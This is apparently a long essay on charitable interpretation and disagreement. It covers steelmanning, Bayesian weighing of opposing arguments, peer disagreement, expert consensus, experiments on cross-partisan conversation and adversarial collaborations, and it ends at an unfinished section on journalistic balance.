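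Researchers could test whether philosophers demand charity unequally by counting how often referees and commentators ask for it, and from whom. They would have to compare people who make similar criticisms, because someone who often criticises famous authors will hear more appeals to charity than someone who rarely does, even if their colleagues treat them alike. Whatever the result, a person who asks for a more charitable reading should be ready to supply one, so that the critic can check it against the text.

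Lockard is reluctant to abandon charity altogether because she thinks doing so would commit philosophers to a politics of purity. Stevens reports that Lockard accepts charity in some contexts as a way to support marginalised voices. For example, a professor could help a student develop her half-formed criticism of Kant, instead of developing only Kant's reply.

### Using a steelman in a conversation

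When the councillor returns to the tenant, she should answer the argument he gave before she offers her own. If she went straight to her plan for restricting conversions, he would not learn what was wrong with his argument and might think she was changing the subject.

She should then make clear that the improvement is hers. One commenter on the story of the Roman recommends phrases such as "You could also say that..." because they leave the other person free to disagree. The councillor might say, "I would add a limit on conversions, although you haven't asked for one." If she later reports the discussion to colleagues, she should keep the two proposals separate then too.

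She also needs to ask whether people who hold the view would accept the change. The tenant can speak only for himself, so she could compare her proposal with what renters' organisations have published. Preston and Singh complain about loopholes, so they might welcome limits on conversions. They would probably be less keen on her earlier idea of compensating tenants whose rents jump, since they object to treating housing as a commodity.

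Sometimes two people can agree on a conclusion without resolving their different reasons for it. In a comment that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky suggests that a person who rejects someone's reason but grants the conclusion because of another argument can say so and ask whether that is enough to move on. He warns that the answer may be no, because the original reason may matter later. If the councillor supports rent control only as insurance against rising rents, she might vote to end it once the council can pay compensation. The tenant, who wants to prevent evictions, would still want to keep it.

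If the tenant rejects her improved version, she may still have found a better policy. She can propose it to the council as her own, and he can speak against it.

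## How far a good opposing case should change your mind

Suppose a councillor opposed extending rent control until she built a better case for it than a tenant had given her. Before she changes her vote, she should ask how likely she was to find a case that good even if the policy would fail. A skilled barrister can make an impressive speech for a guilty client, so an impressive speech from him is only weak evidence of innocence. The strength of an opposing argument as evidence likewise depends on who looked for it and how.

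### What a successful search shows

Suppose a school governor thinks there is a 30% chance that starting lessons an hour later would improve exam results. She asks a colleague who knows the research and argues well to make the best case he can for the change. If later starts do improve results, she thinks he has a 90% chance of making a case she finds good. If they don't, she still gives him a 60% chance, since most popular proposals have a few studies that support them.

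Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7.

*New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)*

The example of the hundred unorthodox claims used the same rule. If the colleague succeeds, the governor multiplies her original odds of 3 to 7 by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 4.5 to 7, a probability of about 39%. If he searches honestly and fails, she multiplies the original odds by 10/40, which gives 0.75 to 7, or about 10%.

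His failure would change her mind about twice as much as his success would, because she expected him to succeed. By her estimates, he had a 69% chance of success overall, counting both the possibility that later starts work and the possibility that they don't.

Now suppose an opponent of the change shows her a foolish letter from one of its supporters. He could have found such a letter just as easily whether or not the change would work, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30%.

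| What the governor learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable advocate makes a good case | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| A capable advocate searches honestly and fails | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| A critic finds a foolish supporter | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 30% |
| A beginner makes a good case | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| A beginner searches honestly and fails | 80% | 95% | 27% |

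A failed steelman can therefore be stronger evidence than a successful one, but the reverse is true when the advocate is a beginner. Failure changes the odds by a larger factor than success only if the advocate's chances of success with a good proposal and with a bad one add up to more than 100%. They add up to 150% for the colleague and 25% for the beginner. A governor who dislikes the proposal, tries to build the case herself and gives up after ten minutes is much closer to the beginner, so her failure is hardly evidence.

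The 60% is a guess, but she can test it by asking the colleague to argue for several policies that careful trials have already shown not to work. She should decide what counts as a good case before she hears the arguments. If most of them meet that standard too, this one should not change her mind much.

The calculation covers only the fact that the governor's colleague produced a good case. If his case cites a trial in forty schools, she can look up the trial and see how the researchers measured results. The trial is then evidence in its own right, and it may be much stronger evidence than the fact that he found something to cite. She should not add the two effects together as if they came from independent pieces of evidence.

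### When weak support lowers belief

A person who supports a claim with a poor reason may reveal that he has no better one. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this on 95 students, who read an invented application from James Driver to study mathematics at university. Some then read a reference in which the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his A-levels said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Those students became less inclined to accept him.

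The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term, although the difference between the two references was significant only on a one-tailed test. The remark about punctuality slightly improved James's chances when the maths teacher had first praised his ability.

Harris and colleagues explain the fall with Bayes' rule, by treating the teacher's silence about James's ability as evidence. If *h* is the claim that James is good at maths and *n* is the event that the referee doesn't mention it, the silence counts against James when

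*P(n | h) < P(n | not-h)*

In words, the referee must be less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a poor one. This holds for a teacher who knows James's work and wants to help him, but not for a tutor who knows nothing about it. We reason similarly when a timetable doesn't list Oxford and we conclude that the train doesn't stop there. The explanation also fits the students' estimates of these probabilities. Of the 62 who read only the weak reference, four gave estimates that did not satisfy the inequality, and none of the four marked James down. The later article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), again attributes the fall to an inference from critical missing evidence.

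The same test applies to arguments. If a well-funded campaign for later school starts offers only a quotation from a tired pupil, the governor can reasonably suspect that it found no favourable trials. She can infer nothing about the trials if she hears the remark from the pupil himself, because he would not know about them.

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported a similar fall in 2011 but considered it a mistake. They asked people how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. According to Brown University (2011), people who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about it. But others who judged the tax credit on its own thought it made the outcome more likely. The psychologists called this the weak evidence effect.

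They also found it when money was at stake. Participants could take a certain $10, or get $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. Those who learned that a Republican in a close race had won an endorsement were less willing to bet on the party. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quoted a version of the question in which the endorsement came from the *Denver Post*.

Fernbach and colleagues argue that people focus on the one weak cause they have read about and forget the others, while people who read about no cause think of their own reasons, which are often better. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, the second of the five experiments ruled out the other explanation, that people take weak evidence as a sign that there is no stronger evidence. Some commenters on the post were unconvinced, since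 people making a claim usually give their best evidence for it.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the commenters' explanation with a game. A contestant sees five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and shows one to a judge. He wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches. If he shows a six-inch stick, a judge who takes it at face value will lean slightly towards "longer". But a judge who expects him to show his longest stick will conclude that the others are all six inches or shorter, so the average is probably below five.

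The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, and then acted as judges. About two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. After these participants saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7, where 50 was neutral, while the others averaged 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is hard to explain if judges never considered how the contestant chose the stick.

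Each explanation is probably right in some cases. Fernbach and colleagues also asked people to bet on whether milk would spoil by a certain date, and mentioning a 30-minute power cut made them less willing to bet that it would. Nobody was using the power cut to persuade them, so forgetting other causes seems the better explanation there. To tell this error from the sensible inference, a reader can ask whether the person who gave the weak reason would have known a stronger one, if there was one, and wanted to use it.

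Sloman noted that people could exploit the effect by emphasising their opponents' weakest argument. This is the weak man tactic again, and the reader's best defence is to notice who chose the argument. A critic who wants the other side to look foolish has no motive to show its best evidence, so the reader can infer nothing when that evidence is missing.

Weak arguments can also make a good case less persuasive. In one of four experiments reported in *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024), young adults read an advertisement for a yearly health check. Their average opinion of it was 3.56 out of 5 when the only argument was early detection of disease. It fell to 3.11 when the advertisement also gave three very weak reasons, such as a free video about cholesterol, but rose to 4.07 when the three added reasons were moderately good. The experiments used topics that mattered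 little to participants, and the weak arguments always came first. A free video does not make early detection less useful, so a reader who has found the strongest argument should judge the case by it and ignore the weak ones.

### When an equally good judge disagrees

Sometimes a person learns that someone else disagrees before hearing any argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) recounts an example by the philosopher David Christensen in which five friends split a restaurant bill. Christensen calculates that each owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should now be about equally confident in the two answers. He should not conclude that each owes $44, since neither of them got that answer.

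Philosophers call the friend an epistemic peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defines a peer as someone you think is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. He defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own, even if yours is correct.

1. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races and never learn who won.
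2. Suppose you may be 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree.
3. After many disagreements, you could then be almost certain that your record is better than hers.
4. But you have checked her answers only against your own, which gives you no evidence that you are the better judge.

Therefore you may not favour your own answer.

Opponents of this view think that you can sometimes keep your opinion. Peter van Inwagen suggests that each person may have an insight he cannot put into words. Richard Feldman replies that the other person may have one too, so the two are still evenly matched. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 and says she would doubt him rather than the sum. Elga can largely accept this, because he lets you consider beforehand who would be right if a friend's answer seemed insane to you. For example, if your friend calculates that each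 person owes $450 for a modest dinner, the mistake is more likely to be his than yours.

Thomas Kelly raises a more difficult objection to splitting the difference. Suppose two people study evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but both misread it, and one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they compromise, they settle on 80%, which the evidence doesn't support. Christensen answers that they may have responded reasonably to each other even though their belief still reflects their original mistake. His answer implies that people who compromise should also go back to the evidence.

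The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly every political opinion, since clever and well-informed people hold the opposite one. Elga denies this with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion or count her as a peer. If Ann sets all these questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth by. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) similarly argues that we have no grounds for counting people as peers when we disagree with them so deeply, although disagreement may still call for agnosticism on harder questions such as the death penalty.

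Elga's answer prevents widespread doubt, but it lets people defer mostly to those who already agree with them. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* points out that someone who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion loses a reason to re-examine her own. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how much the bare fact of disagreement should count.

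Understanding an opponent therefore matters most for questions that Elga's answer doesn't settle. Ann may rightly give Beth's conclusion little weight, but Beth may know a medical fact that Ann doesn't, and Ann can check it without first deciding whether Beth is her peer. Understanding can also settle a disagreement between peers. If Christensen's friend shows her working and they both see that she forgot to carry a 1, he can return to $43 without assuming that he is better at arithmetic. Or she may have included a drink that he left out, in which case they were answering different questions.

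When two people have shared all their reasons and neither can find a mistake, understanding each other better won't resolve their disagreement. They should then give the disagreement more weight than they did before they talked, because they have ruled out the easy explanations for it.

### A persuasive case against expert consensus

A layperson who reads a convincing attack on expert opinion is rarely the experts' peer. Christensen describes someone who thinks about a question for ten minutes and reaches a conclusion, then learns that a thousand people have independently and unanimously rejected it. Most of them are cleverer, know the evidence better and have thought about it much longer. He says the person should now believe the thousand are right.

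Bayes' rule can quantify Scott Alexander's reason for trusting archaeologists over arguments he found convincing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the experts are wrong, and their critics have a 95% chance of persuading him if the experts are wrong and an 80% chance if they are right. Being persuaded should raise his estimate only from 5% to about 6%. If a specialist starts at the same 5%, but critics would persuade her 80% of the time if the consensus were wrong and only 10% of the time if it were right, being persuaded should raise her estimate to about 30%.

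The forum post *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains when an expert's opinion should matter less. If experts form their beliefs by examining evidence, their agreement suggests that good evidence exists. Someone who has already seen all that evidence learns little more from their agreement. A specialist therefore has good reason to rely on the arguments, but a layperson has seldom seen all of them and cannot always judge the ones they have seen.

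He can look for other signs of expertise. The encyclopedia lists five that Alvin Goldman proposed:

- the experts' arguments and their answers to rivals
- agreement from other specialists
- the opinion of people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

Laypeople are usually worst at judging arguments, which are what a persuasive book offers them. They can more easily check whether a forecaster's predictions came true.

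Mizrahi (2019), in *A Reply to Botting*, is more sceptical of experts, arguing from studies of expert performance that one expert's judgement does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. Even if he is right about single experts, many experts who reach the same answer independently can be reliable together, provided that each is right more often than not. Elga makes the same point with the example of 99 equally good mathematicians who all disagree with you about a sum.

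The weight of expert consensus depends on the experts having worked separately. If a thousand doctors rely on one review article, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the article itself. Consensus also deserves less weight when specialists seldom find out whether they were right, when they would lose money or their jobs by dissenting, or when the question lies outside their field. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but her training gives her no special knowledge of how the lost lessons will affect pupils' later earnings.

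A layperson may also know something that the experts have not considered. Elga imagines that he has been seeding the clouds, and that a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, a nurse who discovers that a clinic's refrigerator failed overnight should ask what vaccine specialists would think of doses that had become warm, rather than rely on the general consensus that the vaccine works.

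A layperson impressed by an argument against the expert consensus should find out whether specialists have already heard it. If they answered it years ago, the consensus already takes it into account. If it depends on a recent discovery, he can wait for their answers or ask one of them. A reply that addresses the argument should reassure him more than one that only mentions the critic's lack of qualifications.

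### When the facts do not settle the policy

Suppose the school governors eventually all expect later starts to raise average exam marks by two points and to cost fifty families with early shifts an extra £20 a week in childcare. One governor supports the change because all the pupils benefit, while another opposes it because the families who would pay are among the poorest. As with rent control, more evidence about these effects would not settle the dispute.

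The governors still have to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. A doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient can suspend judgement, but if she waits, she has in effect chosen not to operate. If the governors postpone their vote, they likewise keep the present timetable for now.

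The consequences of a mistake matter here too. At 39%, the first governor might reasonably have supported a one-term trial with a single year group, since the school could easily reverse it. But 39% would be a poor reason to sign a ten-year contract for later buses.

Facts can end such a dispute without changing anyone's values. If the school found money for a free breakfast club, the poorer families would no longer bear the cost, and the second governor might vote for the change. So the governors should ask each other which facts would change their votes before they commission more research.

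They can also argue about the values themselves. The first governor might point out that her colleague voted for a longer summer holiday, which cost the same families more. He might reply that the holiday gave those families something they had asked for, or realise that he had overlooked the cost. If he has a good reason for treating the two cases differently, she learns what he objects to, which may not be the cost alone.

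## What charitable engagement does to people who disagree

Suppose the two school governors talk about later starts for an hour. Afterwards, the first may be able to state her colleague's objection more accurately. She may also like him more, change her vote, or better estimate how later starts would affect exam results. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. She could learn exactly what he thinks and like him less, or come to like him so much that she accepts his mistaken figure for the cost of childcare.

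Researchers have studied feelings and opinions more than understanding or truth, probably because a short survey can measure them. To measure understanding, they must compare one person's account of a view with what its holders say, as in the studies of couples and the Ideological Turing Test. To test whether beliefs have become more accurate, they need a question with a known answer, and few political disputes have one. Unfounded conspiracy theories are an exception, and *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes conversations that weakened people's belief in such theories.

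### Sounding receptive

Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, studied the wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. They developed an algorithm to identify it and turned the results into a recipe. Julia Minson now teaches the style as four habits with the initials HEAR:

- Hedge claims with words such as "sometimes" or "perhaps".
- Emphasise agreement, as in "We both want to..."
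- Acknowledge the other person's view, as in "I think you're saying..."
- Reframe in positive terms, and use fewer phrases like "does not" and "will not".

Northwestern University's one-page guide *Conversational Receptiveness* also recommends limiting "because" and "therefore", which can sound like a lecture. A doctor following this advice might tell the hesitant parent, "I think you're saying that officials don't look hard enough for harm. We both want problems found early, and perhaps the reporting system catches more of them than people expect."

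Yeomans and colleagues tested the style in three settings. Government executives discussed contentious policies in pairs, and they thought more highly of partners they found receptive, both as teammates and as advisers. Executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict how their partners judged them in these roles. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, readers found writers who followed the recipe more persuasive and more desirable as future collaborators.

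The first two results are correlations, which may arise because receptive editors avoid the worst quarrels. The experiment is better evidence that wording matters, but it measured how readers felt about the writer and how persuasive they found the message, which is different from whether they changed their minds.

The recipe also doesn't ensure that anyone has understood anything. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a follow-up, focuses by design on behaviour rather than internal states. A doctor could say "I understand that you're worried about needles" in a receptive tone to a parent who has never mentioned needles. People also struggle to produce the style without help. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, those told to sound receptive become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said.

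Some of the advice conflicts with arguing well. According to an interview published by DailyGood, hedging makes a claim less dogmatic without changing the message. This is true when the speaker is unsure, but a doctor who tells a parent there were "perhaps" no deaths in a trial, when he knows there were none, misinforms the parent. A doctor who avoids "because" may also leave out reasons the parent needs to assess. The doctor could acknowledge the parent's worry first and then give his reasons in full.

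### Stories on the doorstep

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments on whether canvassers could change voters' opinions by exchanging stories with them and listening without judgment.

The first experiment, about unauthorised immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections. Canvassers knocked on doors unannounced and asked voters what they thought about a policy. In the full version, they then asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, told a story about an immigrant they knew, and encouraged the voter to draw conclusions from both. They did not criticise hostile remarks, and they ended by correcting common misconceptions and giving arguments. A second group heard the corrections and arguments without the stories, and a third had a one-minute chat about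 something else.

The researchers followed up with surveys that seemed unrelated to the visits. The full conversation shifted a combined measure of policy opinions and prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the policies favourable to immigrants, compared with 29% in the group that talked about something else. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The effect of the full conversation was still detectable about four and a half months later.

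These averages include people who closed the door soon after opening it. Among voters who began to discuss the policy, the estimated effect was 0.12.

The full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the shorter one 5, so the extra time might explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because of their second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people. Some canvassers only showed voters a video, in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. Others showed the video and also exchanged personal stories with voters. The video alone took less time but had about the same effect. In a third experiment, phone calls had a smaller effect.

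The second experiment also shows that voters need not tell their own stories. It does not show whether the stories or the non-judgmental listening caused the effect, because every successful version included both. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later tested several uses of stories separately and found support for perspective-getting, which here means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

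All three field experiments measured opinions and feelings about a group. The canvassers had chosen their conclusion before the conversations began, and campaigners for a false claim could use the same technique, so the results do not show that such conversations make beliefs more accurate. The canvassers may also learn from the conversations. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that activists can become less hostile to the other party when their work lets them hear voters' perspectives.

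### Talking about a perfect day

In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired American Democrats with Republicans they had never met and asked them to talk by video. In the first study, all 478 participants talked about their perfect day for about 12 minutes. The researchers told some of them beforehand that their partner supported the other party.

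Participants who were told this felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" than those who were not. Santoro and Broockman compare the change to reversing two decades of growing hostility. The added warmth had disappeared three months later. Even at first, the conversations had no clear effect on nine outcomes related to democracy, such as support for cooperation between the parties or willingness to vote against a candidate who broke democratic norms.

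In a second study, with 338 people, some pairs discussed their perfect day and others discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other one. Discussing a perfect day again produced warmer feelings, but neither political topic reliably affected them. Oddly, the perfect-day group was only slightly more likely than the comparison group to realise that their partner supported the other party, so it is less clear what caused the difference.

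| Study | Conversation | People in the whole study | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Immigration, stories and arguments | 2,374 | Opinions and prejudice | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Kalla and Broockman | Immigration, arguments only | 2,374 | Opinions and prejudice | 0.02 (not reliable) | About 4.5 months |
| Kalla and Broockman | Transgender people, personal stories and video | 1,858 | Opinions and prejudice | 0.08 | 1 month |
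| Kalla and Broockman | Transgender people, video only | 1,858 | Opinions and prejudice | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Kalla and Broockman | Transgender people, by phone | 2,637 | Opinions and prejudice | 0.04 | 1 month |
| Santoro and Broockman | Perfect day, first study | 478 | Warmth | 0.34 | No effect at 3 months |
| Santoro and Broockman | Perfect day, second study | 338 | Warmth | 0.41 | Same day |
| Santoro and Broockman | Faults of the other party | 338 | Warmth | 0.15 (not reliable) | Same day |

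The perfect-day conversations show that people can feel warmer towards opponents without understanding their politics any better, since people can enjoy hearing about an opponent's perfect day without interpreting any of his arguments.

The political conversations come closer to charitable engagement, and their effects differed by topic. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to than the comparison group. Those who discussed the other party's faults talked longer, about 18 minutes, and became more convinced that such conversations are important. When Santoro and Broockman listened to some of the recordings, they heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party. An opponent who admits a fault may seem less extreme than expected, although the researchers have not yet tested this explanation.

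Other trials suggest that warmer feelings can last. In an experiment described in CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, a conversation with a supporter of another party reduced hostility for at least three months. People expected discomfort but enjoyed these conversations as much as those with allies, though they learned slightly less from them. In Providence Business News' *Talking it out may ease political rifts*, researchers who brought more than 500 people from around Philadelphia together in person in 2019 were also optimistic. Rossiter and Carlson conclude from earlier randomised experiments that conversation can reduce hostility across topics and settings. The claim that conversation can reduce hostility now seems well supported, but how long the effect lasts is unsettled.

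### Twenty-five short treatments

Treatments are hard to compare when each research team uses different participants and questions. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by testing 25 ideas from academics and practitioners in one experiment with 32,059 Americans. The treatments were short and included videos and informational messages.

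Many of the treatments reduced hostility towards the other party. The most effective presented sympathetic, relatable people with different political beliefs, or emphasised identities that both sides share. Fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues found that different methods worked best for that: correcting mistakes about what the other side believes and warning that democracy could collapse. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *How to reduce partisan animosity*, Robb Willer, who helped lead the project, discussed effects that outlasted the treatments.

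The megastudy and Santoro and Broockman's experiments suggest that people can come to like their opponents without becoming more committed to democracy. The benefit of correcting mistaken beliefs is less certain, since Dias and colleagues found that it had weaker and less consistent effects. The megastudy is good evidence about how to reduce hostility but only indirect evidence about charitable interpretation, because a participant who watches a video about a likeable opponent does not have to work out anyone's reasons.

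### Forecasters who barely moved

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, or to design a test they all accept. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. Some were specialists in the subject, and others were forecasters with good records on many kinds of question. They spent weeks on each other's arguments.

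The Forecasting Research Institute had found large disagreements between such groups in a 2022 tournament, and ran the new project in April and May 2023 to learn what caused them. Participants looked for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

The concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. These are the estimates of 22 people in 2023 and are no guide to the risk today.

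The participants had heard each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the gap. They differed over the long-term future of AI and over who had the burden of proof. A sceptic may think anyone predicting an unprecedented catastrophe must supply strong evidence. Someone who is concerned may reply that people building machines more capable than themselves must show that the machines are safe to build.

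Bayes' rule shows how much such starting points matter. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If both groups instead see evidence that is only three times as likely, the sceptics should go from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and the concerned group from 20% to about 43%. Both groups have responded correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points.

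The groups agreed more about longer periods. When the question covered a thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a major fall in population, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Part of the original dispute was therefore about timing and which outcomes counted. That is a gain in understanding, though it hardly changed anyone's answer to the first question. The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from working together.

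### Rival theories of consciousness

Laboratory scientists who disagree can agree on an experiment, while forecasters have to wait for events to settle their dispute. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this in a project described in advance in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

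Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a brain network broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it.

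Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity with three methods, including electrodes already implanted in people with epilepsy.

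The workspace theory predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but none of the 655 that the researchers analysed showed both. A few electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect the pattern. Integrated information theory did better on duration, because some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture. But certain areas there did not stay synchronised for that long, as the theory had predicted they would.

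Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, and they declined to name a winner. They published each camp's interpretation alongside their own. Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the missing synchrony partly on a shortage of electrodes. This was a reasonable objection, since the analysis used 12 electrodes in the early visual areas and 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

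The agreement did not ease the dispute in the wider field. More than a hundred researchers remained unpersuaded that integrated information theory deserved a fair test, and in September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, they signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience.

Other researchers have questioned how much such tests can settle. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that some rival theories share the prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so the failed prediction counts against them too, and argues that the larger problem is in the measurements. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a different collaboration, warns that if every theory makes a prediction about a test, the test may concern something peripheral to some of them. Supporters of those theories can then accept a failed prediction without giving up much.

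The project still gave people who had accepted the failed predictions a reason to revise their beliefs, which a friendly discussion might not have done. It also led to plans for further tests. The consortium has been preparing a second large experiment, according to the Bernstein Network. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the theories in monkeys and mice.

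*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scientist in this last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Some of the scientists may have exaggerated their own flexibility, but their answers suggest that opponents more often refine their theories than abandon them.

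### What the studies leave out

Most of the people in these studies had chosen to take part. Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 voters to the first survey of their immigration experiment, and fewer than 4% completed it. Of the 7,756 people who completed Santoro and Broockman's first screening survey, 478 had a conversation, partly because the software had to pair people who were free at the same time. Santoro and Broockman caution that their results apply only to people willing to have a video call with a stranger, so someone drawn into an argument at work may react differently.

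The participants also had time and little to lose by listening. The forecasters had two months, and the immigration canvassers spent about six weeks improving their script. Strangers on a private call could admit a fault in their own party without colleagues finding out. The consciousness researchers did have reputations at stake, so it mattered that they agreed on the tests beforehand and left the data to neutral teams.

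A hostile public argument has few of these advantages. The speakers may care more about their audience than about each other, and they can lose supporters by conceding a point. The Wikipedia study comes closest to this setting, but Wikipedia editors are trying to improve the same article and have rules for doing so. Velez and Liu's finding that harsh arguments hardened people's positions is a reason to avoid insults, but it does not show that a charitable reply would win over a hostile opponent. None of these experiments measured how such a reply affects onlookers.

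None of them directly compared charitable with uncharitable interpretation either. To do so, a researcher could pair up people who disagree and ask half the pairs to restate each other's arguments until each person accepted the other's version, while the remaining pairs talked for the same time without that instruction. A month later, everyone would predict their partner's answers to new questions, rate their feelings towards the other side, and state their own opinions again. If the dispute included a factual question whose answer only the researcher knew, she could also check who had moved closer to it.

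## Reporting a disputed view to the public

Anyone who reports a dispute to the public has to decide how prominent to make each side, as well as describe each side accurately. A doctor who spends an hour discussing one parent's doubts about a vaccine risks little beyond lost time. If a radio producer gives the same doubts an hour on air, thousands of people hear the arguments and also learn that the producer considered them worth the airtime.

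### What an invitation tells an audience

The philosopher Levy (2019) argues in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* that an invitation to speak is evidence about the speaker. He calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how someone formed a belief rather than about the belief's subject. A university's invitation suggests that the speaker knows something, because the university chose him over many other people, whereas a man who climbs on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner gains no credibility because he chose himself.

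Levy thinks that an invitation to speak is evidence that the speaker is worth hearing, and that arguments against her view cannot undo this evidence. If a university invites someone who denies climate change, a second speaker can refute her claims without changing the fact that the university thought her worth hearing. Only facts about the invitation could weaken that evidence, for example that she had made a large donation. Levy concludes that a host sometimes has good reason to refuse a platform to someone whose view it knows to be false.

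A reader of Levy's essay objected that a speaker who is refused a platform can present the refusal as proof that powerful people are suppressing the truth. Levy agreed, but replied that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say the debates took place, and that whether refusing or granting a platform is more dangerous may depend on the issue. *Not up for debate* adds that there can be reasons to refuse a platform on an open question and to grant one on a settled question, so it isn't enough to ask whether the question is settled.

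Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, applies Levy's argument to the news. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused, and the programme went ahead with another guest. Terzian argues that the broadcast gave listeners misleading evidence that the denier was credible and that the question was still open. The question seemed open partly because of its wording, since people seldom open a debate with a yes-or-no question if they already know the answer.

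A listener might then reason that because two credible people disagree, it is best to suspend judgement. Aikin and Casey call this bothsiderist reasoning, and Terzian points out that it is often sensible. If the only two painting experts at a university disagree about who painted a picture, its owner should suspend judgement. But a newspaper reader who does the same will go wrong if the reporter has left out that one expert relies on a method nearly all art historians reject. Terzian places most of the blame on the news organisation, because few readers can check such things.

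### Counting balanced articles

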